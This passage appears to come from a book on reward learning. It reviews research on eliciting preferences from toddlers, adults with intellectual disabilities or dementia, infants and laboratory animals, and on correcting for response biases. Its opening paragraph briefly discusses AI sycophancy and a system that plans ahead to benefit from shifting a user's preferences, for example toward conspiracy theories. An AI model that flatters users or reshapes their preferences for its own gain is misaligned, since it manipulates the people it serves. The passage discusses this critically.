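Planning further ahead can make a system better or worse for its users. After the ChatGPT update, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This could discourage flattery that users later regret, just as a recommender system that plans ahead may avoid clickbait because it loses users' trust. But a longer view also gives the system time to benefit from changing people, as it does with Bob, whereas a system that considered only its next recommendation would leave him alone.

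The numbers don't determine which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematical structure could describe a machine that persuades Bob to take up exercise, which he dreads at first and then loves. To many people, that influence would seem desirable. They suggest that future models could let people express preferences about how their own preferences change, so that Bob could say in advance that he would welcome the exercise but not the conspiracy theories. The learner would have to ask him about these preferences too, and the wording of the question could sway his answer.

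## Young children and confused adults: answers shaped by the form of the question

The wording of a question can influence anyone's answer, but some people's answers depend almost entirely on its form. Toddlers often name whichever option they heard last, and some confused adults say yes to whatever an interviewer suggests. Psychologists call such a tendency a response bias. These answers sound like anyone else's, so nothing in the data shows the learner that anything is wrong.

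### The last option named

In *Cake or broccoli?*, Sumner, DeAngelis and colleagues (2019) asked 24 children of about two to make choices for a bear, such as whether it should take a lunchbox or a backpack to school. After each choice, the child got a sticker of the chosen item. Much later, the researcher asked the same questions about a second bear with the options reversed. A child who preferred backpacks would pick the backpack both times, and so would choose the second option half the time. When the children answered aloud, they chose the second option 85.2% of the time, and 22 of the 24 individually showed a bias toward it.

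The bias also appeared when other words followed the options, so the children weren't just echoing the last word of the sentence. It didn't depend significantly on how common the words were, although the questions included some that few two-year-olds know, such as "khaki" and "ganache".

If a child still hadn't answered after hearing a question twice, the researcher held up the two stickers and asked again. Children who then pointed chose the second option 51.6% of the time, which is not a significant bias. Sumner and colleagues conclude that the bias is limited to speech, but the children who pointed could also see both options, which may have helped as much as pointing did. They also may not have been pointing at what they wanted. Because the researcher reversed the order, a child who pointed at random would also have chosen the second option about half the time.

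The same bias appears in ordinary conversation. In transcripts of adults talking with children, the researchers found 534 questions that offered two options, and the children picked one of them 58% of the time. Two-year-olds favoured the second option, while three- and four-year-olds chose each option equally often. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because nobody repeated the questions in reverse order. Parents may also have hinted at an answer with a look or a gesture.

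The bias returned in older children when the options were harder to remember. Another 24 children, aged three and four, helped name toys by choosing between invented words such as "Stog" and "Meeb". On average they favoured the second name, and more strongly when the names had more syllables, although a few children consistently favoured the first. Limited working memory would explain this, since hearing a long second name could make them forget the first, but the explanation remains uncertain because children who did better on a separate memory test were no less biased.

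*Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions* offers another explanation, which applies to adults too. When an interviewer reads options aloud, the second one interrupts the listener's thoughts about the first. Sumner and colleagues expect a similar bias in anyone whose working memory is under strain, for instance from lack of sleep, alcohol or a disorder that affects memory, but they didn't test this.

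The study asked children about bears and invented names, so few of them can have cared much about the answers. Its title comes from a joke that parents may want to ask "Would you like cake or broccoli?", in that order. The study doesn't show that children would choose broccoli over cake just because it came last.

### Correcting for the order

Suppose a household robot asks a two-year-old "Milk or juice?" every morning, always in that order, and the child says "juice" 85.2% of the time. The two-option formula converts this rate into a difference in reward:

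R(juice) − R(milk) = log(0.852 / 0.148) = 1.75

The robot would conclude that the child clearly prefers juice, even though a child with no preference and the average bias from the experiment would give the same answers. Asking on more mornings would only make the robot more confident in its conclusion.

The robot can allow for this by adding a position term, b, to its choice model. This is a bonus that an option gets for coming second:

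P(second option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(second) − R(first) + b)))

If the robot asks in only one order, it can't separate the bias b from the difference in reward, because only their sum affects the answers. It therefore has to ask in both orders. Suppose the child really prefers juice, with a reward difference of 1, and has a bias of 1.75.

| Question | Second option | How often the child picks it | log(rate / (1 − rate)) |
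|---|---|---|---|
| "Milk or juice?" | Juice | 94.0% | 1.75 + 1 = 2.75 |
| "Juice or milk?" | Milk | 67.9% | 1.75 − 1 = 0.75 |

The child usually picks the second option in both orders, but does so more often when it is juice. Half the difference between the two logarithms, (2.75 − 0.75) / 2 = 1, is the true preference for juice. Half their sum, (2.75 + 0.75) / 2 = 1.75, is the bias toward the second option.

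The robot needs the position term even if it asks the question in both orders. If it uses each order equally often, the child says "juice" 63% of the time, which the ordinary formula converts to a preference of only 0.53. The robot would correctly infer which drink the child prefers, but would underestimate the strength of that preference by almost half.

Under the corrected model, some answers are also much better evidence than others. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to the child preferring juice by 1 and preferring milk by 1, and asks "Milk or juice?" If the child says "juice", the probability that they prefer juice rises only from 50% to 58%, because a child with this bias often says the second option anyway. If the child says "milk", the probability that they prefer milk rises to 84%. The bias cuts the expected information from an answer by almost half, from 0.16 bits to 0.09.

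This illustration applies a group average to one child, but real children differ. Suppose a child with no preference picks the second option only 70% of the time, which corresponds to a bias of 0.85. If the robot asks in one order and subtracts the average bias of 1.75, it will infer a preference of 0.9 for whichever drink it names first. To avoid this error, it has to estimate each child's bias, which takes many answers. Even with 20 answers in each order, its estimate of a true preference of 1 would typically be off by about 0.5. The robot could estimate the bias faster by pooling the child's answers to many different questions, but only if the bias is the same for all of them, and the experiment with invented names suggests it isn't.

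A bias that comes and goes is also a problem. Suppose the child repeats the second option without thinking on half the mornings, and on the others follows a preference of 1 for juice. They then pick the second option 87% of the time when it is juice and 63% when it is milk. The same calculation gives a preference of 0.66, which is in the right direction but too small. If a child always repeats the second option, both rates are 100% and the answers contain no information about drinks, so the robot would do better to hold up the two cartons.

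### Questions that make no sense

Children are often asked yes-no questions. *Young children's response tendencies toward yes-no questions concerning actions* cites a 1994 review in which 64% of the questions child protection workers asked young children were of this kind.

Children will answer such questions even when no sensible answer exists. In 1980, Martin Hughes and Robert Grieve reported that children tried to answer nonsensical questions instead of asking what they meant. Waterman, Blades and Spencer (2000), in *Do children try to answer nonsensical questions?*, found that this depends on the form of the question. They gave children aged five to eight a mixture of sensible and nonsensical questions. The children tried to answer three quarters of the nonsensical ones that called for a yes or no, but only a small proportion of the open ones. Looking back on this research, Waterman (2024),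 in *From the archive*, gives "What do feet have for breakfast?" as an example of an open question, which children were much more likely to call silly. Asked whether a jumper is angrier than a tree, they tended to say yes or no. (The consensus was that jumpers are angrier.)

Three weeks later, Waterman and colleagues asked the same children which of the questions were sensible and which were silly, and they were nearly always right. They had therefore answered the silly questions for some reason other than thinking they made sense. A learner may find out more about whether a child understands a query by asking "Is that a silly question?" than by looking at the child's answer.

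Adults do something similar with sensible questions that they can't answer. In *Interviewing children and adults* (Waterman, Blades and Spencer, 2001), 128 children and 23 adults heard two short stories and then answered questions about them. The stories didn't contain the answers to half of the questions. When these unanswerable questions asked for a detail, most people of all ages said they didn't know. When they called for a yes or no, most of the children and just over a fifth of the adults gave one.

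Young children's bias in answering yes-no questions changes with age. According to *Do young children always say yes to yes-no questions?* (2003), two-year-olds consistently tended to say yes, and three-year-olds gave mixed results. Four- and five-year-olds showed no bias when they could understand the question, but tended to say no when they couldn't. A reward learner that adjusted all these children's answers for a bias toward yes would make the older children's errors worse.

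### What children infer from a second question

Asking in both orders means asking twice, and children may take the repetition as a hint. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2020), in *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow-Up Questions*, argue that this is a reasonable inference. They examined conversations between mothers and young children, looking at how the mothers reacted to answers that could be checked. After a correct answer, the mothers asked again 8% of the time. After a wrong one, they did so 35% of the time. A child who started out 50% sure of an answer and then heard the question again could apply Bayes' rule:

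0.08 / (0.08 + 0.35) = 0.19

The chance that the first answer was right has fallen to 19%, although nobody has said it was wrong.

In two experiments, four- and five-year-olds guessed which of two cups hid a sticker, and the experimenter then asked whether that was their final guess. In the first experiment, 14 of 22 children switched if the experimenter had looked under the cups, and 7 of 22 switched if she hadn't. In the second, the figures were 12 of 18 and 6 of 18. If the children had switched only because they were confused or had forgotten their first guess, what the experimenter knew shouldn't have mattered.

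If the robot asks "Milk or juice?", hears "juice", and immediately asks "Juice or milk?", a child who takes the repeated question as a hint to change their answer will say "milk". The child has then picked the second option both times, so the robot will record a position bias that the child may not have. The hint should be weaker for a question about wishes, since the robot can't know the answer better than the child does. But about a third of the children switched even when the experimenter knew no more than they did. Sumner and colleagues reduced this risk by asking many other questions between the two versions and by introducing a second bear.

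It may also help if the respondent understands that the asker doesn't know the answer. Waterman recalls that people more often admitted not knowing an answer when they believed the interviewer hadn't seen the event. A robot could tell the child that it doesn't know which drink they like, though these studies were about facts rather than preferences.

### Who produces the yes?

Similar patterns occur in adults with intellectual disabilities, who may have difficulty with reasoning, reading and abstract ideas. *Outcome Measures in intellectual disability*, a review of questionnaires, lists three common biases: saying yes whatever the question, saying no to everything, and choosing the last option in a list. It also notes that some people can't keep a question in mind while deciding how to answer, especially a complicated one, and that some answer formats produce more bias than others.

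Researchers disagree about what causes the yes-saying. An influential 1981 paper by Carol Sigelman and colleagues attributed it to the respondents and concluded that interviewers should generally avoid yes/no questions. Later researchers often described these respondents as submissive. The psychologist Mark Rapley argued that the interview produces much of the yes-saying. Pilnick, Clegg and colleagues (2010), in *Questioning the answer*, describe one of Rapley's examples, an interview with a woman called Anne. She answers "no" to a survey question, but the form only accepts "never", "sometimes" or "usually". The interviewer offers "never?" and then "sometimes?", and Anne keeps to her answer. She changes it to fit the form only when the interviewer adds "or usually".

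Anne gave a perfectly good answer, and the interviewer kept asking until she gave a different one, but someone who saw only the form might conclude that she gives in easily. Rapley calls this "pseudo acquiescence". One transcript can't show how common it is, but later studies also cast doubt on the original claim that yes-saying is more common in people with intellectual disabilities and increases with the severity of the disability. *The adaptation of self-report measures* (Kooijmans, Mercera and colleagues, 2022), a review of 49 studies, reports that attempts to confirm this claim gave mixed results or contradicted it.

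Both accounts can be partly right, since a person who finds a question hard may also rely more on the interviewer's reactions. The difference matters to a learner's designers because they can change the interview. A program that accepts only "A" or "B" and repeats the query after any other reply puts the respondent in Anne's position. If someone says "not the red one, it's too hot", the program should record that reply or stop asking the question.

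Removing the fixed answers doesn't always help either. Pilnick and colleagues recorded eight meetings at which young people with intellectual disabilities discussed leaving school. At one of them, a young man called Stephen was invited to add anything he liked to the agenda. He hesitated, then said he couldn't think of anything. Stephen may have had plenty of wishes about his future, but he had to come up with them on the spot. A choice between two activities might have been easier, although it would have limited him to what somebody else had thought of.

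### Making questions easier to answer

In a 2022 review, Kooijmans and colleagues rate their confidence in each piece of advice. They have high confidence in offering a "don't know" option, which gives people an alternative to picking an answer at random. They also recommend three-point scales for most people with mild to moderate intellectual disabilities, and up to five points for people with milder difficulties. Yes/no questions remain useful despite worries about bias, because more people understand them than any other kind. An interviewer can follow a yes with another simple question, such as "sometimes or always?"

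*Effect of Indoor Climbing on Occupational Self-Efficacy and Employability* (Vreuls, Mockenhaupt and colleagues, 2022) applied several of these ideas in German workshops for people with disabilities. The researchers read every question aloud in simple language and showed the answers "yes", "somewhat" and "no" on separate cards. When someone skipped up to a fifth of the questions, the researchers filled the gaps with the average of that person's other answers. This keeps more people in a study of group averages, but a learner shouldn't fill in missing preferences this way, because it would be inventing answers to the questions the person found hardest.

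Researchers agree less about pictures. Many recommend them, but the review found little evidence on which kinds work for whom, and a picture that someone doesn't recognise may confuse them further. In *Experiences of participation in people with intellectual disability*, most participants found pictures and read-aloud text helpful, but one said there were so many pictures to look at that they didn't know what to answer.

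A later study by Kooijmans, van Langen and colleagues (2024), *Does adapting a self-report instrument to improve its cognitive accessibility*, tested a set of changes to a self-report questionnaire together. About 18 Dutch adults with mild intellectual disabilities or borderline intellectual functioning answered 30 questions about their everyday skills and explained each answer to an interviewer. One participant thought a question about making important decisions only after "carefully weighing pros and cons" had something to do with cooking. A participant who never said hurtful things answered "never" when asked whether he refrained from saying them, which counted as the opposite of what he meant.

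The researchers then rewrote the questions with help from people with intellectual disabilities. They used shorter sentences, added photographs, and split a complicated scale into two steps, first asking whether the person can do something and then how often they do it. The participants answered the new version at least three months later.

| | Original version | Adapted version |
|---|---|---|
| Answers showing a good understanding of the question | 65% | 86% |
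| Scores that matched the person's own explanation | 71% | 88% |
| Scores higher than the explanation justified | 24% | 8% |
| Times a participant called a question difficult | 44 | 16 |

Some of the improvement may be due to practice, because everyone answered the original version first and there was no comparison group. The same two researchers did the interviews, helped adapt the questions and judged the explanations, so they knew which version each answer came from. The questions were also about skills rather than preferences. Even so, the explanations reveal misunderstandings that the scores would have hidden, such as the "never" that meant "always".

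Most of the research that Kooijmans and colleagues reviewed left out people with severe intellectual disabilities, often because they couldn't speak well enough to take part. A designer therefore can't assume that this advice, such as using a three-point scale and a photograph, will work for them.

### Everyday preferences in dementia

People with dementia may forget a question before they finish answering it, or a conversation within minutes, but they may still have their preferences. In 2001, the gerontologists Lynn Feinberg and Carol Whitlatch reported that people with mild to moderate cognitive impairment could give consistent answers about their preferences and choices in daily life. This suggests that a learner shouldn't dismiss someone's answers because of a diagnosis or a low score on a memory test.

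A repeated answer is more likely to come from a lasting preference if the person doesn't remember the earlier interview. Someone with a good memory may repeat last week's answer because they remember giving it.

Giving the same answer twice may also reflect a lasting bias. A person who says yes to everything will say twice that choosing their own clothes matters to them. An interviewer can check by also asking whether they would like somebody else to choose their clothes. A yes to both questions would show that something is wrong. The second question should avoid negatives such as "Would you not like to choose?", which confuse people. Alternatively, the interviewer can ask "Do you like to choose your clothes, or do you like your daughter to choose them?" and swap the options on another day. This avoids yes-saying but risks a bias toward the last option, which the learner can estimate from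 answers in both orders.

### The clinical test of capacity

Doctors often have to decide whether a confused patient can make a choice about treatment. The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso developed a widely used approach that examines four abilities. These abilities overlap with what reward learning requires of a respondent.

| What the clinician looks for | What a learner needs from the respondent |
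|---|---|
| Understanding: the patient grasps the relevant facts about the options | They understand the options as the learner does |
| Appreciation: the patient recognises that these facts apply to them | They know the question is about their own wishes, and can picture the options happening to them |
| Reasoning: the patient compares the options in light of what matters to them | Their choices follow from what they want |
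| Expressing a choice: the patient communicates a decision and keeps to it long enough for doctors to act | Their answers come from the same settled preferences |

The last row shows the largest difference. A clinician needs a patient to keep to a decision only until someone can carry it out, whereas a learner that combines answers from many weeks assumes that the preferences behind them stay the same throughout.

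Clinicians also ask patients to explain the options in their own words and say why they chose one, which gives them evidence that a learner usually lacks. A toddler who says "backpack" and a patient who repeats the last treatment named have both expressed a choice, but neither has shown that they understand it. A robot that records only which option someone picked therefore tests the fourth ability, expressing a choice, and assumes the person has the other three.

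A clinician and a learner also use the result differently. The clinician has to decide whether the patient may make the decision. If not, someone else may have to make it, and under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, that person must act in the patient's best interests. The patient can still have wishes about the decision. A learner doesn't have to make an all-or-nothing judgement like the clinician's. It can treat a doubtful answer as weak evidence, as the corrected robot does when the child says "juice".

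A person's capacity to decide depends on the decision. Pilnick and colleagues cite an estimate that more than two million people in England and Wales lack the capacity to make at least some decisions about their lives, but many of them can make others. Someone who can't weigh up a move to a care home may know that they hate noise at mealtimes. A learner should likewise judge separately whether a person can answer each kind of query. Someone who can't compare two simulated paths of a robot arm may have no trouble choosing between tea and coffee when both cups are on the table.

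## Infants and animals: choices without language

In a choice test, researchers offer an animal or infant two real options and record which one it takes. Because a mouse can't compare two descriptions, for example, researchers can let it drink from either of two bottles. The learner can treat the choice like any other comparison and apply the two-option formula unchanged.

### One model for people, monkeys and mice

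In *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, Pfefferle, Talbot and colleagues (2025) fitted the same model to choices made by people, macaques and mice. People saw seven photographs in every possible pair and pressed a key for the one that gave them more positive feelings. Six macaques had 15 minutes with two bottles at a time, from a set of five drinks: banana juice, grape juice, water, salt water and bitter quinine. Eleven mice had two drinks available for 24 hours at a time, in a cage that identified each mouse by an implanted chip. The researchers counted the drink a macaque consumed more of, or the one a mouse visited more often to drink, as the animal's choice. They repeated every animal test with the drinks swapped round, because an animal that always goes left would otherwise seem to prefer whichever drink is there.

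The model gives each option a worth value. This is exp(reward), scaled so that the values of all the options add up to 1, and it turns the two-option formula into

P(A over B) = worth of A / (worth of A + worth of B)

For one set of drinks, the mice's choices gave worth values of 0.52 for almond milk, 0.30 for apple juice, 0.15 for water, 0.02 for sour diluted acid and 0.01 for quinine. A mouse would therefore choose almond milk over apple juice with a probability of 0.52 / (0.52 + 0.30), or 63%, and over quinine with a probability of 98%. Because the values must sum to 1, adding a sixth drink would lower most of them even if the mice's tastes stayed the same.

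Pfefferle and colleagues use two measures to judge whether such a ranking can be trusted. The intransitivity ratio is the share of triples in which one individual's choices are circular, such as water over salt, salt over sugar and sugar over water. Three comparisons can turn out in eight ways, two of them circular, so choosing at random would give a ratio of about 25%. The consensus error measures disagreement between individuals. It is 0% if they all choose the same option, 20% if they split nine to one, and 100% if they split evenly.

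| Who chose | Options | Consensus error | Intransitivity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 people | Very different photographs | 34% | 2.8% |
| 16 other people, two years later | The same photographs | 24% | 0% |
| 48 people | More similar photographs | 63% | 4.4% |
| 6 macaques | Very different drinks | 20% | 0% |
| 11 mice | Very different drinks | 16% | 0% |
| The same 11 mice | More similar drinks | 85% | 32% |

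People disagreed about the similar photographs, but few of their choices were circular (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A), so most people seem to have had their own ranking. The mice's choices among similar drinks were no more consistent than random choices. Perhaps the mice could barely taste the differences, since as a group they ranked the weaker of two sugar solutions above the stronger one. The model still produced worth values for these drinks, so a learner that used only those values would not detect the inconsistency.

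The researchers could check the photograph results against ratings by about 100 other people, but no such ratings exist for mice. The rank correlation was 0.96 in both groups that saw the very different photographs and 0.86 for the similar ones.

Testing mice on every pair of drinks takes a lot of time, because five drinks make 10 pairs and ten drinks make 45. Well-chosen comparisons save effort, as they do with people. Pfefferle and colleagues simulated adding a drink to a ranking after testing it against only some of the others. When they compared water only with its neighbours in the ranking, apple juice and the acid, it ended up in its true place in all 200 simulations. When they compared it only with the acid and quinine, both of which it easily beat, it did so in just 16.

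### What an animal will pay

A mouse that always picks almond milk over water shows which it prefers, but not how much it cares. In a consumer demand test, researchers make the animal work for one option and raise the price until it gives up. If each extra nosepoke (pushing a sensor with its nose) costs the mouse c, it should keep working for almond milk as long as

R(almond milk) − R(water) > number of extra nosepokes × c

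The highest price it pays therefore measures the difference in reward, in units of nosepokes.

Kahnau, Jaap and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the value of preferred goods based on consumer demand*, tested 12 mice this way. One corner of the test cage supplied a drink for one nosepoke on the first day and required one more nosepoke each day after that. The next corner always supplied another drink for one nosepoke, so no mouse went thirsty. A mouse left the test when it failed to make the required number of nosepokes in the first corner for two days in a row. To measure dislikes, the researchers put water in the first corner and an unpleasant drink in the second.

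| Drink the mice worked for | Drink in the cheap corner | Highest price any mouse paid | Approximate fall in drinking when the price doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Quinine | 64, when the researchers stopped | 15% |
| Apple juice | Water | 22 | 65% |
| Water | Sour acid | 22 | 61% |
| Almond milk | Water | 18 | 67% |
| Stronger sugar solution | Water | 13 | 59% |
| Weaker sugar solution | Water | 8 | 53% |
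| Water | Salt water | 7 | 70% |
| Water | Water | 7 | 42% |

Ten of the 12 mice still worked to avoid quinine when doing so took 64 nosepokes. Their visits to the corner lasted about 16 seconds when one nosepoke was required, 38 seconds when 32 were required and 64 seconds when 64 were required. Each extra nosepoke therefore added about three quarters of a second throughout, which suggests that a nosepoke is a reasonably steady unit, at least in time.

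Economists call a good a necessity if people keep buying it when the price rises, and a luxury if they don't. The last column applies this idea to mice, but it can mislead. When the price doubled, drinking fell less for water with more water next door than for almond milk, which makes the water look more like a necessity. But the mice also had much less drinking to give up. At the lowest price, the fitted curves give only about 15 visits a day for this water, against about 106 for almond milk.

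Prices and choices can also rank the same options differently. The mice chose almond milk over apple juice in the choice tests, but the highest price for apple juice was above that for almond milk. This may mean little, because the highest price depends on a single mouse, all the mice had the drinks in the same order, and illness reduced the group from 12 to seven over the nine months. Still, the pattern is similar to that of the people who chose one bet but put a higher price on the other.

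Mink show a clearer difference between how long an animal uses something and how hard it will work for it. *Choice, control, and animal welfare* (Englund and Cronin, 2023) describes mink that spent four times as long in their nest boxes as in a swimming bath but worked much harder to reach the bath. Their levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose when they lost access to the bath, but not when they lost the nest box. If a learner had to remove one of the two and judged by time spent, it would have wrongly removed the bath.

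### Choosing for another reason

When both corners had water, the mice had nothing obvious to gain by working harder for it. They did drink more from the corner that required less work, but over half were willing to make seven nosepokes for water they could get with one in the other corner. Biologists call this contrafreeloading, and several species do it. Kahnau and colleagues suggest that work may be rewarding in itself for laboratory mice, which have little else to do. If so, the mice understood the options differently from the researchers, who were offering water for two amounts of work. For a bored mouse, the corner that required more work also offered an activity.

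Kahnau and colleagues propose a benchmark of seven nosepokes, counting only more than seven as evidence that a mouse wants the drink itself. By this standard, the mice showed no measurable desire to avoid the salt water and hardly any desire for the weaker sugar solution. Without the water-only test, both results would have looked like mild preferences.

In a T-maze, an animal walks up a corridor and turns left or right, and researchers often treat the turn as its choice. Pfefferle and colleagues cite a test with almond milk in one arm and apple juice in the other. Mice that had strongly preferred almond milk in earlier tests alternated between the arms and rarely drank anything. They probably weren't treating the maze as a choice between drinks. Popular Science's *Lab mice might be doing their own experiments* describes research suggesting that mice in laboratory tasks continually explore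 and re-test the rules. A mouse checking what each arm contains should alternate even if it strongly prefers almond milk. A learner that recorded only the turns would have no record of the untouched drinks, which were the clue that the mice may not have been choosing between them.

Capuchin monkeys sometimes choose an option to keep it available. In an experiment that Englund and Cronin describe, monkeys chose between two icons that gave the same average reward but differed in risk. Each time a monkey picked one icon, the other shrank, and it eventually disappeared unless the monkey picked it. The monkeys had a favourite, but they occasionally picked the other icon, which restored it to full size.

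A learner that scored each icon only by its immediate reward would treat these choices as mistakes, or conclude that the monkeys liked both icons nearly equally. Here too the learner would misdescribe the options, because one choice delivered a reward and also kept a second icon on the screen. The learner could correct this by adding the value of what follows to the immediate reward, as IRL does, but it would still have to find out why the monkeys wanted the second icon. They may value choosing for its own sake, since capuchins in another experiment preferred to choose the order of their tasks even when the computer would have assigned the order they had picked before.

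### Choices that change

Other animals understand the options well enough but want different things at different times. *Behavioral Methods for Severity Assessment* (Kahnau, Habedank and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by the biologist Marian Dawkins in which hens normally preferred a cage with litter and no food to a wire-floored cage with food, but chose the wire floor after a period without food. A learner that combined both sets of choices would infer that hens are nearly indifferent, although they had a clear preference on each occasion. The assumption of one fixed reward function fails here unless the learner counts hunger as part of the situation.

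Some changes in preference have no such obvious cause. Maia and Volpato (2016), in *A history-based method to estimate animal preference*, put 24 young Nile tilapia, one at a time, in a tank with yellow, green, red and blue compartments. They recorded each fish's position every 30 seconds for an hour a day over ten days. Many fish favoured different colours on different days, so a test lasting one or two days could easily have misidentified a fish's preference.

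The preference index adds up a fish's visits to each colour, gives later days more weight, and subtracts the average for all four colours. A positive result counts as a preference. Including older visits prevents one odd day from deciding the result, and giving recent visits more weight lets the index follow a lasting change. One fish began with a strong liking for blue and later switched. The index showed the switch three days later than the raw counts did, because the older visits also slow its response to real changes.

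By this measure, 19 of the 24 fish had clear colour preferences, but these differed between fish. Among the 11 that preferred only one colour, five chose red, three green, two yellow and one blue. An earlier two-day study had reported that the species prefers yellow light, but lighting every tank yellow on the basis of a group average would suit few of these fish.

However, the method can't show that a fish has any preference, because some colour nearly always comes out above average, even for a fish that swims at random. Maia and Volpato accept that their procedure always finds at least one preferred item. The test tank also stayed in the same position throughout each fish's trials, so a fish that liked one side of the room could appear to like a colour.

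### Infants who reach for the same side

Researchers who study infants usually record what the infants reach for or how long they look at something. In a 2007 experiment by Kiley Hamlin and colleagues, infants watched one character help a climber up a hill and another hinder it. All 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds then reached for the helper. Neha Mahajan and Karen Wynn later reported that infants also prefer puppets that share their taste in food. When infants picked a food first, 84% then chose the puppet that liked the same one.

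Each infant in these studies chose a puppet only once. In *Use of Repeated Within-Subject Measures to Assess Infants' Preference for Similar Others*, Cruz-Khalili, Bettencourt and colleagues (2019) let 44 infants aged 8 to 15 months choose repeatedly. The infants watched two lamb puppets, one in a yellow shirt and one in orange. One puppet acted as if it liked graham crackers and disliked green beans, and the other did the opposite. An experimenter who didn't know which puppet was which then offered each infant both puppets at least five times, varying which side each puppet was on.

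In five consecutive choices, 33 of the 44 infants (75%) took a puppet from the same side at least four times. Random choices would produce this pattern 37.5% of the time. Only six infants chose the puppet that shared their taste at least four times, while about eight would be expected to by chance. Two-year-olds who pointed at stickers showed no bias towards the second option, but infants who reach evidently tend to favour one side. Varying the sides, as the researchers did here, can keep this bias from distorting a group average, but a single reach may reveal little more than an infant's favourite side.

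The puppets may have encouraged this habit, because they differed only in shirt colour. Cruz-Khalili and colleagues cite research in which infants kept reaching for the same place when two targets were identical, but not when one was highly distinctive. Repetition may also have contributed. One group of 12 infants showed no clear pattern in their first three to five choices, but ten of them favoured one side in the next five.

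The food choice was also doubtful evidence of what the infants liked. In the second experiment, 13 of 24 parents said their infant rarely or never ate green beans, and 19 said the same of graham crackers. An infant who picks up an unfamiliar food may be curious about it without knowing whether they like it. The researchers would then be testing whether the infant preferred a puppet with the "same taste" when the infant had no settled taste. This would break the requirement that respondents can judge options they haven't experienced.

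Larger studies have since cast doubt on the original result about helpers. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, late 2024) reported a test of the hill scenario in 37 laboratories on five continents. The laboratories tested 1,018 infants, of whom 567 were included in the analysis. Among infants who watched a character being helped or hindered, 49.34% chose the helper. Among those who watched the same movements with an inanimate object, 55.85% chose the character that pushed the object up. Neither figure differed significantly from chance.

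Defenders of the original finding argue that infants' preference for helpers is real but depends on the test. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, point to reviews that still find a preference overall after including the failed replications. They also ran online experiments with 141 infants in which one puppet lost its ball and another returned it or took it away. Infants looked longer at a puppet that always helped than at one that always hindered. When one of the two puppets acted out of character once in five events, the results were mixed or showed no preference.

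Both findings can be right, because one study measured reaching after events on a hill and the other measured looking after events with a ball. But both findings concern groups, and a learner that serves one infant needs responses which that infant would repeat tomorrow. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reviews a decade of studies by a consortium of infant laboratories. The consortium confirmed that infants on average prefer the sing-song speech adults use with babies, but the measure of this preference has low reliability when researchers test the same infant twice. Testing more infants makes the average more precise but does not make any one infant's result more reliable. McMillan and colleagues add that a longer look may mean surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and the tasks rarely show which.

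### Only what they have tried

Pfefferle and colleagues gave the mice each drink separately for 24 hours before comparing any of them. A mouse that has tasted both drinks doesn't have to imagine either one, and imagining the options is the hardest part of answering a hypothetical query. But relying on experience limits choice tests to options that researchers can provide and whose effects come soon enough for the animal to connect them with its choice.

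A dog that pulls away from the vet's door shows that it dislikes what happens inside. It can't show whether it would accept an injection to avoid a disease next year, because nobody can present the future disease to it as an option. If a cat spends a weekend in a new house before its owners move, its behaviour will show how it reacts to a short stay in a strange place, but not how it would take to living there. Similarly, parents can find out which spoon their infant reaches for, but not whether the infant wants a vaccination.

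Researchers can extend the limit slightly with conditioned place preference. They repeatedly give an animal a drug in a compartment with a dotted floor, for example, and a harmless substitute in one with a striped floor. Later they offer both compartments without the drug. If the animal spends more time on the dots, it probably liked what happened there. The animal can therefore judge a past experience without repeating it, and researchers have used the method to study painkillers. Kahnau and colleagues warn in their 2020 review that an animal may also stay somewhere because it is familiar or because it is looking for food. The method still can't show how an animal would judge an experience it has never had.

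An animal's reliable choice between familiar options can still be a poor guide to its interests. Many animals strongly prefer saccharin, which gives them no energy, and some prefer alcohol despite the harm it does. In these cases the learner may have inferred the reward function correctly, but the animal's keeper would be unwise to act on that function alone.

### Watching animals without offering a choice

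Some passive methods, which don't require the animal to understand a test, let researchers look for signs of how it feels. Jirkof, Rudeck and Lewejohann (2019), in *Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare*, report that rats make calls at around 50 kilohertz in pleasant situations and 22 kilohertz in unpleasant ones, both too high for people to hear. Researchers have found no equally clear distinction in mice. The meaning of other signs depends on the circumstances. A mouse in pain may build a poor nest, but an elaborate nest may only mean that the mouse is cold.

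Researchers have used IRL to try to infer the goals of worms, pigeons, rats and migrating seabirds from where they go. They usually assume that one reward function explains everything the animal does. This assumption doesn't fit a mouse that runs to food when hungry and then looks for a quiet place to rest. A single reward function would always give some value to both food and rest, so it would predict neither the rush to the food nor the long sleep.

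*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead divides a long recording into periods, each with its own reward function. The model infers both the reward functions and when the mouse switches between them. The chance of a switch can depend on where the mouse is. A mouse that has just drunk and is still beside the water spout will probably turn to something else, but may be thirsty again after some time away. The rewards can also depend on where the mouse has recently been, because a place it has just explored may no longer interest it. On two sets of animal recordings, this model did better than versions that ignored the animal's history.

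In *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior* (October 2026), Jha, Shi and colleagues applied a similar approach to mice hunting crickets and mice learning a labyrinth. The model found a small set of objectives that the mice switched between during the hunts, which a choice test would have had to interrupt for each comparison. In the labyrinth, it traced how the mice's inferred rewards changed as they learned. In both cases it predicted actions that the researchers had held back from training, and it could generate long stretches of realistic behaviour.

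These predictions are evidence that the inferred rewards summarise the behaviour well, but they don't establish that the mouse wants what the rewards describe. As Rawat and Rust point out, many reward functions can produce the same behaviour, and letting the rewards switch or depend on the past gives the model even more ways to fit it. If a mouse stops chasing a cricket, the model may infer a new objective even if the mouse was only tired or had lost sight of the cricket. Researchers also choose labels such as "water seeking" themselves, by looking at where the inferred reward is high.

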